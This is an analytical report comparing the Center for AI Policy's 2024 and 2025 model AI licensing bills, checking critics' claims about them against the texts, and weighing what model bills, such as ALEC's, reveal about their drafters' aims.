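Three months after launching RAAIA, the Center for AI Policy asked Congress for much less. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) makes three short proposals, on cybersecurity standards, preparation for AI emergencies and protection for whistleblowers. The announcement does not propose permits, a new agency or prison sentences. The emergency proposal would require preparedness for AI threats but does not mention a power to shut anything down.

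This time the group gave its reasons. An election was coming, the year's session was short, and members of both parties were busy distinguishing themselves from each other, so the group looked for proposals that could win consensus. It did not suggest that it had changed its mind about licensing, and nine months later it published another licensing bill.

### The revised bill of 2025

RAIA, released on 29 April 2025, covered only the largest general-purpose systems and exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). At 2023 prices, $1 billion buys about 10^27 operations, a thousand times the threshold at which RAAIA's testing began. The company in the last section's worked example, with its $5 million training run, would have been exempt from RAIA.

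RAIA's $1 billion threshold addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that the 2024 threshold was too low, but it may be too high. RAAIA's permits depended on what a model could do, so they covered a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous. RAIA, as the release describes it, would not cover such a model. A limit in dollars also loosens faster than one in operations, because chips become cheaper. The release does not make clear whether the $1 billion refers to a single model or to everything a company trains.

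RAIA exempted narrow AI with limited applications altogether. In 2024, narrow systems had only received a shorter form.

Under RAAIA, a developer would have gone straight to a panel of agency judges. The biggest change was that it would first need an independent private auditor to confirm that its safeguards were adequate to prevent a catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit. The government would keep the final decision but would no longer need to do all the technical work itself. The value of the audits would depend largely on who chose and paid the auditors, since an auditor who relies on a developer for business has a reason to be lenient.

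The release mentions a permit for deployment but none for training or for possessing weights. It replaces RAAIA's hardware permit with minimum standards for data centres, covering physical security, cybersecurity and checks on customers' identities. If the other permits were in fact dropped, a company could have finished a dangerous model and used it internally before anyone had to approve it, which is one of the cases that led Anderljung and colleagues to consider licensing development. The data-centre standards would have helped against theft but would not have prevented this internal use.

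RAIA kept emergency powers, with "specific procedures" for government intervention and compensation for innocent parties, according to the release. Gladstone had proposed something similar, but Mowshowitz's list of the 2024 powers includes no such compensation. The release leaves out who could declare an emergency and for how long, so it is unclear how much RAIA softened these powers.

Criminal penalties are harder to trace. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy listed "civil and criminal liability measures" among RAAIA's key provisions, but the 2025 release refers only to "liability reform", with a standard of care for developers. The omission is weak evidence either way about whether the group had dropped the prison terms. When it first posted RAAIA in March 2024, it described the liability section as "civil liability reform", although that bill contained sentences of up to 25 years, and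 it used the same phrase for RAIA. The standard of care does not prove that strict liability had gone either, since RAAIA had combined strict liability with a duty of care.

Several changes, above all the higher threshold, fit the criticisms of 2024, but the Center for AI Policy might have made them for other reasons. It did not present any change as a concession, and its 2025 release does not compare the bill with its predecessor or credit a critic with a change. On its page about the model legislation, the group called RAIA "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress and "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. It was willing to see the bill split up, did not insist on credit, and offered hesitant offices another action plan with three "bite-sized" policies.

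The table compares the three documents. RAAIA and RAIA are model bills, while the Gladstone plan is a consultancy report with illustrative numbers.

| | RAAIA (2024) | Gladstone plan (2024) | RAIA (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Registration and monthly tests from 10^24 operations; permits for models with dangerous capabilities or near the frontier | Example tiers at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations; the agency would set the real ones | General-purpose systems whose developers spend at least $1 billion on training |
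| Permission needed | Separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | Licence to train and deploy above one threshold; no training above a higher one | Deployment permit after a private audit; any other permits unknown |
| Emergency authority | President for up to a year, longer with Congress's approval; Administrator can act first | Suspension of licences up to a general moratorium; companies could sue over unjustified losses | Government intervention with compensation for innocent parties; who decides and for how long unknown |
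| Maximum penalty | 25 years in prison | Prison possible; maximum unknown | Unknown |
| Open weights | No outright ban, but a high-concern model could hardly qualify for deployment | Urgent consideration of a ban for powerful models | Unknown |

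## How did critics and journalists describe the 2024 draft, and were they right?

On 9 April 2024, the day of RAAIA's official launch, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote on social media that it was the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. He later built a magazine article around that claim. Much of what alarmed him was in the draft. It would have let an appointed official halt frontier AI work and made it hard for courts to overturn a rule that made the regime stricter. But Chilson exaggerated how many developers the bill would have affected, and he wrongly claimed that it exempted the agency from the law under which Congress reviews new rules.

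### What the critics wrote

Chilson is a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Reason. His launch-day post, which Mowshowitz reproduced, called the new agency a "government jobs program for doomers who want to regulate math". ("Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause human extinction.)

In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Chilson treated the bill as evidence about the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with each dollar, and he argued that a powerful faction of them had become fixated on doomsday. He wrote that extremists publish manifestos but rarely propose legislation "exposing just how far they're willing to go", and he thought RAAIA was such legislation. He conceded that SB 1047, the California bill that the Center for AI Safety sponsored, was milder than RAAIA, but said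 it could have a "similarly authoritarian effect".

Pairing the two bills could easily have led readers to think that permits and long prison terms were close to becoming law. The California Senate had already passed SB 1047, but RAAIA had no sponsor in Congress, as Chilson acknowledged near the end of the piece.

Three other critics wrote short posts, which Mowshowitz collected. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning a rule that bars people from speaking or publishing without official permission. Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, criticised the severability clause, which covers what happens if a court strikes down part of the law. He paraphrased it as almost amounting to a claim that AI is "too scary to follow the constitution". The commentator Jeremiah Johnson attacked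 the drafters' competence and said the bill would only hurt the cause of regulation.

News coverage was calmer. Politico Pro, a subscription service for policy professionals, reported that the draft had no congressional sponsors yet. It also reported that, according to Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy had held around 80 meetings on Capitol Hill about the bill and four briefings for congressional staff. The lack of a sponsor after that many meetings suggests that few members were eager to put their names to the bill, but it does not necessarily mean that Congress had rejected the idea, since the group was still looking for a sponsor on launch day.

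At least one website got the bill's status wrong. *The Dawn of Regulation*, an online commentary, wrongly reported that the U.S. Senate had "recently unveiled" the act and that Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Gary Peters were leading it. The confusion may have begun because Heinrich and Young belonged to the "Gang of Four", a bipartisan group of senators working on AI. The commentary's summary of the bill's contents is otherwise recognisable, including the AI Judges and the appeals board, so a reader who checked a few provisions against the draft might have believed the rest.

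### The replies

Green-Lowe answered Chilson on 8 July 2024 in a letter to the magazine, calling the article "deeply misleading". He disputed three points, about weather models, open-source projects and the length of an emergency shutdown. He did not address the chip registry, the courts, Congress or the comparison with SB 1047. These included some of the most serious charges, but letters to the editor are short, so leaving them out is not an admission. He ended by urging Congress to pass RAAIA "swiftly". That same month, his group asked for far less in a published action plan.

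Mowshowitz wrote a much longer defence in April. He had learned of the bill from Duffield's post, guessed that Duffield worked for Cato or Reason, and complained that such critics "cry wolf all the time". He wanted someone to say which bills were plainly unconstitutional, which were doubtful and which were merely unwise, preferably with probabilities. That is a reasonable request, but it does not answer Duffield, and Mowshowitz never addressed the argument about prior restraint.

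Mowshowitz treated Chilson better. Chilson had posted the passage he most disliked, from Section 6 on rule-making, which Mowshowitz had skipped because he took it for boilerplate. Mowshowitz credited him with quoting the text, went through it clause by clause and conceded several points.

To test Johnson's charge of incompetence, Mowshowitz had shown the bill, without giving his own view, to the acquaintance who disliked the new agency but otherwise found the text professionally drafted. This is one anonymous opinion, and the draft does contain mistakes, including the wrong cross-reference to the emergency powers. A commenter on another copy of the review, *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, was harsher. The commenter counted at least 50 measures that were new to federal legislation and compared the bill to a first-time writer's recipe, in which nobody can tell which ingredient spoiled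 the cake. Johnson had a point about the drafting, but "incompetent" is too strong for a bill that covers permits, appeals and staffing in this much detail.

### Weather forecasts

Chilson wrote in Reason that the agency would govern a wide range of AI systems, "from weather forecasting to weapons", and that companies would need permits before developing software. Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models.

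Very few weather models would have required any contact with the agency. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a leading AI weather model of 2023, on 32 of its own chips in about four weeks. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is roughly 3 × 10^22 operations, about a thirtieth of the 10^24 at which a developer would have had to register. A developer with a much larger weather model could have used the fast-track form.

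Chilson's claim is badly exaggerated. The drafters had singled out his example for lenient treatment. His sentence about software is also exaggerated, because only high-concern systems needed permits. Green-Lowe was closer to the truth but also overstated his case, since a developer who must file a form to get lighter treatment is not exempt in the ordinary sense.

### Open-source users

According to Reason, open-source projects would have had to verify and track all their users' identities and make sure that each user had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, pointing out that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly to them.

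Neither point answers the charge. A project can be exempt from a fee and still have to know who its users are. A better answer is that, as Mowshowitz described the bill, only high-concern systems needed a permit, and the agency would consider identity checks and traceability among other factors when a developer applied for one. A volunteer who published a small image classifier would not have had to identify anyone.

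Chilson's version is exaggerated for open-source projects in general but roughly accurate for high-concern models, since a developer who let anyone download the weights anonymously could hardly have got a deployment permit. The draft had a separate list of considerations for open-source frontier systems, which is presumably where the phrase about a pro-social interest comes from. Mowshowitz sarcastically summarised most of that list as considerations about whether the system might be acceptable if it were not really open source.

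### Six months or two

Chilson wrote that the Administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months "on his own authority". Green-Lowe disputed only the length of time, writing that the powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved them. Both men therefore agreed that an unelected official could stop the industry for weeks before the President made a decision.

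Green-Lowe is probably right about the time limit, since his group wrote the bill and he gave a specific condition for the limit. But his letter was imprecise about weather models, and both figures might come from the bill. For example, the bill could have capped an order at six months and also required the President's approval after two. Mowshowitz's walk-through does not settle the question, because it covers only the President's own emergency powers.

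On the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $1 million a day, so a company that kept paying for idle chips would lose about $60 million in two months and $180 million in six. A company with several runs in progress would lose more. Two months would still be long enough to ruin a product launch.

Chilson also reported powers that Green-Lowe did not address. According to Reason, the Administrator could call on the FBI and federal marshals in an emergency, and could compel testimony and conduct raids, even for "proactive" investigations. Other regulators can demand documents and witnesses, and they work with federal police on searches. Giving a single official those powers along with the authority to close an industry is less usual. The claim that one official could order a shutdown alone is accurate, but it probably exaggerates how long the shutdown could last.

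### One chip without a form

Chilson claimed that moving a single covered chip without the required form would be a crime, and he is probably right. He quoted the draft's wording, and Green-Lowe did not contest it. *The Dawn of Regulation* likewise describes a system in which owners would report their own hardware. Mowshowitz did not mention the offence, but he left out some crimes he thought were standard.

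The meaning of "covered", which Mowshowitz had found too vague, determines how frightening the rule was. If it meant only data-centre chips, most people would never have handled one. Under a looser definition, the rule might have applied to a student who sold a powerful graphics card.

One such chip is no danger by itself, because at 4 × 10^14 operations a second it would need about 79 years to reach the 10^24 threshold. The drafters still had a reason to count single chips, since buyers could avoid a registry that ignored deals of under 100 chips by buying 99 at a time. But they could have addressed this with a rule against splitting orders and a civil fine for late paperwork. They chose instead to impose criminal liability for one missing form, and Chilson was entitled to object to that.

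### Did the bill evade Congress?

Chilson wrote in his launch-day post that six paragraphs of Section 6 were meant to "route around any potential checks from Congress or the courts". He added in Reason that the bill would exempt the Administrator from the Congressional Review Act.

That 1996 act requires federal agencies to send each new rule to Congress. A major rule, such as one with an economic effect of $100 million a year, normally cannot take effect for at least 60 days. Congress can cancel a rule by joint resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers and the President's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber if the President vetoes it. The agency may not then reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless a later law allows it.

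RAAIA would have let the Administrator skip the waiting period if a delay would leave a major security risk in place. This is less radical than it sounds, because the Congressional Review Act already lets the President waive the wait for an emergency or for national security, and lets an agency waive it when it has good cause to skip public comment. RAAIA copied the structure of the President's exception but gave the decision to the Administrator. It expressly preserved Congress's right to cancel the rule afterwards.

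Mowshowitz defended the clause on those grounds and added that, as he understood it, a court could review whether there really was a major security risk. He may have been wrong, because the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it, and the Administrator's decision would have been one.

The draft's next paragraph is much harder to defend. If Congress cancelled a rule, the agency could issue another that differed by at least 20 percent in one material threshold or consequence, because the new rule would not count as substantially the same. The draft's stated reason was that the technology changes fast, so two rules that look alike may differ in substance.

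Suppose the agency lowers the registration threshold from 10^24 operations to 5 × 10^23, and Congress cancels the change because it burdens small companies. The agency could then set the threshold at 4 × 10^23. Because that is 20 percent lower, it legally counts as a different rule, even though it is stricter than the one Congress rejected. The new rule takes effect at once if the Administrator finds that delay is dangerous. To cancel it, Congress has to pass a second resolution, which the President who appointed the Administrator may well veto.

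Mowshowitz called the 20 percent rule "clearly shenanigans" and wanted to delete it, agreeing that Chilson had a strong point. He suggested that an agency that brings back a similar rule should say so openly, and that Congress should have a quick way to reject it again or to accept it if circumstances have changed. The draft also mistakenly cites section 802 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code for the ban on reissuing a cancelled rule, which is in section 801. A court would probably have worked out what the drafters meant.

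The claim that the bill exempted the agency from the Congressional Review Act is therefore wrong. Congress would have kept its veto, and other parts of the draft required annual reports to Congress and congressional consent for any emergency lasting more than a year. But Chilson was right that the drafters had tried to make the veto easy to get around.

### Did it evade the courts?

One of the three clauses on the courts concerned the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Under the doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must show clear evidence that Congress meant to grant it, and a vague old statute is not enough.

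RAAIA therefore included a statement that Congress did intend to delegate power over the major risks of advanced AI, "using any and all of the methods described in this Act". It also authorised the agency to make policy judgments and directed courts to interpret the act broadly. A reader of Mowshowitz's post defended the paragraph as simply confirming that Congress meant the grant to be as broad as it looks. This is a good answer, because a doctrine that requires Congress to speak clearly gives drafters a reason to do so, and it is odd to call that evasion. Mowshowitz accepted that the agency needed broad discretion because he did not expect Congress to keep up with the technology, though he thought the language should make everyone uncomfortable.

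The clause on the standard of review did restrict courts. Ordinarily, a court can set aside a federal rule that is arbitrary, including one the agency has not properly explained. Under RAAIA, if the agency had made a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI stricter, a court could not weaken or cancel the change without "clear and convincing evidence" that cancelling it would pose no major security risk or that the Administrator had exceeded his authority. That is a higher standard than the balance of probabilities, which applies in most civil cases.

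If the agency lowered the benchmark score that makes a system high-concern from 80 percent to 60 without giving a reason, a company whose model scores 65 could sue. Ordinarily, the agency would have to defend its reasoning and would probably lose if it had given none. Under RAAIA, the company would have to show that going back to 80 was safe, which would mean proving something about every model that scores between 60 and 80, including its competitors' models. Otherwise, it would have to argue that the Administrator had no authority to make the change, which would be difficult because the act tells courts to read that authority broadly.

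Rules that loosened the regime had no such protection. The commenter under *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* who counted the novelties added that the agency had to make findings before it relaxed a rule, which is not how federal regulation usually works. The same commenter called the shortened notice period "really wild". Mowshowitz also had reservations about the review clause. He first thought a judge would laugh at it, but he noted that it was narrow and still allowed some review.

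The severability clause looks worse than it is. Most statutes have one, usually saying that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives. The drafters began theirs with a warning that even a short interruption in enforcement "could allow for catastrophic harm". They then kept the rest of the act in force unless that would be counterproductive for safety. If a court struck down the power to refuse permits, for instance, it might be better to drop the permits altogether than to keep a system that approved everything. They also told courts to amend an unconstitutional part rather than delete it, to reduce risk "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution".

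In those last words the drafters told courts to stay within the Constitution, so Mittelsteadt's paraphrase is wrong and exaggerates the clause. The clause is still strange, because federal judges generally refuse to rewrite statutes, which is the legislature's job. Mowshowitz liked the idea and cited Obamacare's requirement to buy insurance, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2012 as a tax. If the Court had decided that it was not a tax, he wrote, a clause like this would have let the judges turn it into one. He admitted that the American system does not normally allow this and wondered whether he had misunderstood something. A court would most likely have ignored the instruction and struck the offending words as usual.

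Chilson's claim about the courts is accurate for stricter rules but exaggerated for the rest of the bill. A company that was denied a permit could still sue after going through the appeals board, though Reason notes that the draft shortened the time for appeals.

### Objections to the wording and objections to licensing

Mowshowitz concluded that opponents objected "exactly because the bill is well written", since it would do a job they did not want done. This is true of some opponents, but not of the commenter who considered the draft unrealistic as legislation despite finding many interesting ideas in it, or of Mowshowitz himself, who supported permits but wanted to delete the 20 percent rule.

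Most of the specific complaints were about wording, and could have been addressed without removing the permits, the agency or the registry. An editor could easily have cut the 20 percent rule and the special standard of review, put in an ordinary severability clause, defined the covered chips and replaced the criminal penalty for a missing form with a fine. Elected politicians were willing to support something in this area. Akin Gump's *Bipartisan Senators Release Framework For Mitigating Extreme AI Risk* (2024) summarises a framework that four senators released in April 2024, a week after RAAIA's launch. It covered the same stages as RAAIA's permits but had no judicial review clauses for opponents to criticise.

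Some readers wanted the bill to go further. Another commenter under *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* complained that it contained no plan for diplomacy. The commenter argued that if the danger of extinction was real, stopping it in America alone would achieve little, and if it was not, America probably did not need the agency.

Chilson objected to more than the draft's wording. He also opposed SB 1047, which had none of these clauses, and he thought a safety agency would probably be hostile to the companies it regulated. People who agree with him would not have supported a more carefully worded RAAIA. The argument over requiring permission in advance has continued without the draft. The Trump administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier models in August 2026, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes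 as voluntary "in name only".

Duffield objected to having to ask permission in advance, which any licensing system requires. He was wrong to call the system unprecedented. In the 1990s the federal government required a licence to export encryption software, which in practice covered publishing the code on the internet. But that precedent helps his case. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide.

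The same reasoning might defeat some AI permits but not others. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also class restrictions on releasing models openly, or on accessing them over the internet, as an administrative prior restraint. This is a significant concession, because their paper is about how to constrain dangerous AI lawfully, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to shut down frontier AI development. On their analysis, RAAIA's weights permit looks fairly safe and its deployment permit looks vulnerable. The hardware permit raises the least free-speech difficulty because it concerns machines.

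A prior restraint can be lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed a licensing system if the censor decided quickly, went to court to justify a ban and got a prompt ruling. RAAIA gave its panels 60 days to decide, and a refused company had to start the appeal itself, first to the board and then to a judge. If a court treated the release of a model as speech and applied the *Freedman* test, the deployment permit would probably fail as written. If it treated a model as a product, like a drug or an aircraft, Duffield's objection would mostly not apply. "Abjectly unconstitutional" was therefore an exaggeration, but he had identified a serious legal problem that neither Green-Lowe nor Mowshowitz answered.

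## Does a model bill show what a movement really wants?

Neil Chilson read RAAIA as a rare look at how far effective altruists would go. Critics on the left have long made a similar argument about the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that brings state legislators and companies together to write model bills. They treat those bills as a list of what big business wants. Close study of ALEC's bills by political scientists and journalists helps to show how much a draft can prove. RAAIA is good evidence that the Center for AI Policy wanted a licensing agency. It is weaker evidence that the group cared about each of the odder clauses, and poor evidence of what other AI safety groups wanted.

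### Who files other people's bills

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) used a leaked ALEC scorecard that listed 231 state enactments of its model bills in 1995. He checked the list against actual laws in ten states and matched nearly all of it, then combined it with a survey of state legislators from the same year.

States enacted more ALEC bills when their legislators were conservative and had little time or money for policy work. A statistical model predicts 14 ALEC bills in states where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most. Among 1,236 legislators in ten states, 53 percent had written or sponsored at least one ALEC bill. For the most conservative legislators, the model predicts that ALEC supplied 35 percent of the bills from those with no committee leadership post and 10 percent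 from those with three or more, who presumably had more staff. Tommy Thompson, later governor of Wisconsin, recalled that he used to take ideas home from ALEC meetings and "disguise them a little bit".

Hertel-Fernandez considered whether legislators sponsored some of these bills to please business, without expecting them to pass. He repeated the analysis on enacted bills alone and still found that legislators without leadership posts relied more on ALEC.

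That test concerns the legislators' sincerity. On the drafters' sincerity, he gave two rather different answers in 2014. In a blog post for LSE, he wrote that ALEC's model bills give scholars "a remarkably clear picture of what business wants from government". In the journal article he was more careful, and acknowledged that the documents do not establish what companies want most, as distinct from what they think is worth asking for. The same limitation applies to using RAAIA as evidence of what a movement wants.

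### Counting copied text

In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of copied bills. Their software compared known model legislation with nearly a million bills introduced in Congress and all 50 states over eight years. It found at least 10,000 bills that legislators had copied almost entirely, and more than 2,100 of those became law. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors. Half knew they had sponsored model legislation, and five insisted that a nearly verbatim copy was their own work.

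One of the reporters suggested on Twitter that nobody had measured this before. In *The Lavatories of Democracy*, a review of a book by Hertel-Fernandez, Farrell (2019) called that claim not "exactly accurate". A more important limit is that the software looked for identical text, so it missed legislators who took an idea and rewrote it.

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later studied AI bills in particular. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026), they compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, with three model bills. They counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 percent or more against sentences in the bill, based on how few edits would turn one sentence into the other. Twelve bills matched a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, nine matched one that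 the software company Workday reportedly wrote, and four matched ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act. In total, at most 25 bills, or 1.4 percent, matched a model. The study did not test RAAIA.

One of the twelve was a U.S. Senate bill, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which followed the Lawyers' Committee text almost line by line but dropped its title on data security. So members of Congress will sometimes file a long AI bill written by an outside group. RAAIA found no sponsor after some 80 meetings, probably more because of its contents than because of who wrote it.

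A match between a model bill and a law does not show who copied whom. ALEC finished its model bill in August 2024, after Utah had enacted a law with the same central feature, a state "learning laboratory" for AI policy.

### Four uses of a model bill

The simplest reason to write a model bill is to get it enacted more or less as written. *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), from ALEC's lobbying affiliate, ALEC Action, urged a state Senate committee to back a bill that the House had already approved unanimously. Authors with this aim look for sponsors, testify for the text and resist changes to it. Their draft shows what they want now, which may be less than they want eventually. In 2011, Arizona legislators used language from groups including the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, in a bill that created school vouchers for disabled students.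 They later extended the vouchers to everyone, but voters rejected the extension by 65 to 35 percent in 2018. Goldwater's chief executive told the 2019 investigators that the best way to handle a big idea is usually to "wade into it" and expand it later.

A draft can also be an opening bid, in which the drafters ask for more than they expect to get, and perhaps more than they want. Someone who asks for a maximum sentence of 25 years in the hope of getting ten has not shown that they want 25. Signs of an opening bid include a fallback position, early concessions, or clauses that the drafters readily trade away.

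If the draft is a menu, its authors would be glad to see a legislator take any clause from it. They presumably think each clause is good by itself, but they need not insist on the combination, and it would be unfair to judge them as if they did. They would probably offer to help adapt single sections and praise other people's bills that contain only one or two of the clauses.

Finally, a group may publish a bill to state a principle, draw attention or raise money. The 2019 investigators concluded that some model bills were little more than "marketing and posturing". Their main example was "Right to Try", which Goldwater promoted with a cancer-treatment company and which passed in 41 states and in Congress. It gave dying patients access to experimental drugs, although the Food and Drug Administration already approved more than 90 percent of such requests. A consultant came up with the name,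 and focus groups liked it. So a bill's success does not prove that its drafters mainly wanted its legal effect. Whether they worked out who would run the scheme and what it would cost is better evidence.

### What the Center for AI Policy was doing

The Center for AI Policy told Congress it could use "part or all" of RAAIA, and three months later Green-Lowe urged Congress to pass the bill quickly. These statements are compatible, since a group can want a whole bill and still accept only part of it.

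There is good evidence that the Center for AI Policy wanted its bill enacted. It held the meetings, and it published the bill's 2025 revision, RAIA, with a cost estimate and a section-by-section explanation, neither of which it would have needed if it only wanted publicity.

There is also good evidence that the Center for AI Policy meant its model legislation as a set of options. In both years it offered to adapt parts of the text, and it supported bills that did much less. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, Green-Lowe "strongly commends" a Senate bill that would have placed a safety review office inside the Commerce Department instead of creating an independent agency.

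The opening-bid explanation fits less well. RAIA asked for permits again after the July 2024 action plan, which suggests the plan was not a fallback position. The Center for AI Policy also objected when other people left out the regulator. In its *Memo* on a set of Senate documents, it complained that the documents gave more work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which it described as committed to voluntary standards and uninterested in regulating. The group would have had little reason to press this point if it had put a regulator in its own draft only to bargain it away.

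The Center for AI Policy did use RAAIA as a statement of principle, though that was not its only purpose. The group's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere*, a response to a bipartisan Senate plan, cited the draft as an example of the action the senators had failed to take.

The Center for AI Policy most likely really did want a dedicated agency that could refuse permission for dangerous AI work, and was willing to accept less. It is less clear how much it cared about the prison terms or the 20 percent rule, because its public statements about RAIA mention neither.

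### The inference at its strongest

A legislator who sponsors a bill cuts whatever would lose votes. By the time the bill reaches a committee, outsiders cannot tell whether its advocates didn't want a missing clause or couldn't get it. Nobody in Congress had made such cuts to RAAIA, so its threshold of 10^24 operations and its prison sentences of up to 25 years were free choices.

Writing a statute also forces people to be specific. Almost anyone can support "oversight" of AI, but a drafter has to decide who may stop a training run, on what grounds and for how long. RAAIA's main features reappeared in RAIA after a year of criticism. If Hertel-Fernandez can use ALEC's drafts to learn what business wants, Chilson can use RAAIA to learn what its drafters want.

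This is a good argument about the main features but a weaker one about the details. Authors who have no sponsor risk little by including an excessive clause, and no legislative lawyer has asked them whether they mean it. The wrong cross-references in RAAIA suggest that the group had not checked every line. The group also faced some political constraints, because it hoped Congress would adopt the text. It may have asked for less than it wanted, as its description of RAIA as roughly a minimum suggests. Critics who think RAAIA exposed the group's full ambitions could therefore be overstating or understating them.

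### One group and the rest of the movement

An ALEC model bill must pass a committee of legislators and companies, and then the board. According to reporting that Hertel-Fernandez cites, the companies have sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators on a committee preferred. An approved bill therefore shows what ALEC will support, but it is a poor guide to what any single member would have written. The Center for AI Policy published RAAIA in its own name, so that bill is better evidence of what the Center wanted but weaker evidence of what anyone else did.

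Other safety groups publicly asked for less at the time. The Center for AI Safety was sponsoring California's SB 1047, which did not require a licence to train a model. In September 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed a House bill to set up a federal centre for research on AI safety and reliability. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists the group as a supporter along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the bill text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), the centre's tasks included helping state governments, universities and companies understand safety problems.

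But the Center for AI Policy is also on the list of supporters. Evidently a group could endorse the research centre and still want a licensing agency, so the list shows what the other groups were asking for but not the most they would have liked. Some groups, such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, openly wanted at least as much as RAAIA proposed.

The group's finances are also modest evidence that RAAIA was not the movement's real programme. In an appeal for donations, Green-Lowe wrote that the group had been unable to get money from "traditional donors" and would have to shut down if it did not raise more within 30 days. If RAAIA had been the movement's real programme, the movement's main funders would have had a strong reason to rescue the group. However, they might have agreed with its aims but doubted its effectiveness.

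### Model bills against licensing

People who oppose licensing also write model bills. Dean Ball, a policy researcher with posts at several think tanks, drafted a federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), in which Congress declares that the tort system, under which people sue for harm, is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to AI. The bill would still require a company that had spent $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in three years to publish a safety framework, including its criteria for stopping training or deployment. The company would set those criteria itself and need nobody's approval. The Federal Trade Commission could seek civil penalties from a company that failed to publish.

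In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers in four areas for three years. One area was disclosure, including disclosure of safety assessments, so the ban would probably have covered some state laws on frontier models. States could still regulate how people use AI.

This draft alone is an incomplete guide to what its author wanted. In April of the same year, Ball (2025) had proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteered. Certified companies would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The draft statute contains no such protection, and its section on lawsuits expressly creates no new defence. Ball may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that one idea suited a paper and the other suited Congress. The draft also has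 slips like those in RAAIA. It numbers two definitions 14 and ends the three-year ban in two separate clauses.

ALEC goes further than Ball in some respects. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026) presents seven of ALEC's model policies and lists mandatory licensing among the proposals ALEC opposes. Under the Right to Compute Act, a state that restricted the lawful use of computing would have to show that the restriction was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A state version of RAAIA's chip registry would have to meet that test unless the legislature exempted it. The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act would create an advisory office that studies AI and can temporarily excuse companies from state rules while they test products.

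Some of these texts draw on ideas from outside ALEC. State Policy Network credits the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, with the state's right-to-compute law, which Morabito says helped inspire ALEC's version. Another of the seven, on taxes, came from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which announced in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that ALEC's members had voted to adopt its draft.

Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) describes the toolkit's contents without speculating about motives. Gizmodo noted that Montana's law was nearly identical to ALEC's model and relayed critics' warnings that such laws could mainly benefit large corporations. Democracy Forward (2025), a liberal legal group, went as far as Chilson did, accusing ALEC of "laundering the priorities of its donors into legislation". It wrote that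 anyone could see ALEC's agenda in its guide to 137 model policies, which covers far more than AI.

ALEC's opponents read its drafts much as Chilson read RAAIA, but they have more reason to fear that the drafts will become law. Democracy Forward cites an analysis that counted 2,900 bills based on ALEC models between 2010 and 2018, more than 600 of which became law. RAAIA never had a sponsor, so its opponents had little reason to worry that it would pass, and they used it mainly as evidence about the people behind other bills.

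## What part did the drafts play in the fights over state bills?

While critics were attacking RAAIA in 2024, the California legislature was considering a milder bill that had a real chance of becoming law. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) did not require a licence, but it would have created a new state office, required developers to be able to shut down their models, and exposed executives who lied about safety to a perjury charge. Its sponsor dropped or narrowed all three provisions, and the governor vetoed the bill anyway. The changes closely match requests from a leading AI company, which objected to the text of SB 1047. Neither the company's letter nor the governor's veto message mentions RAAIA or the Gladstone plan.

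### SB 1047 in April 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and filed it in February 2024. The 8 April version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), came out a day before RAAIA's official launch.

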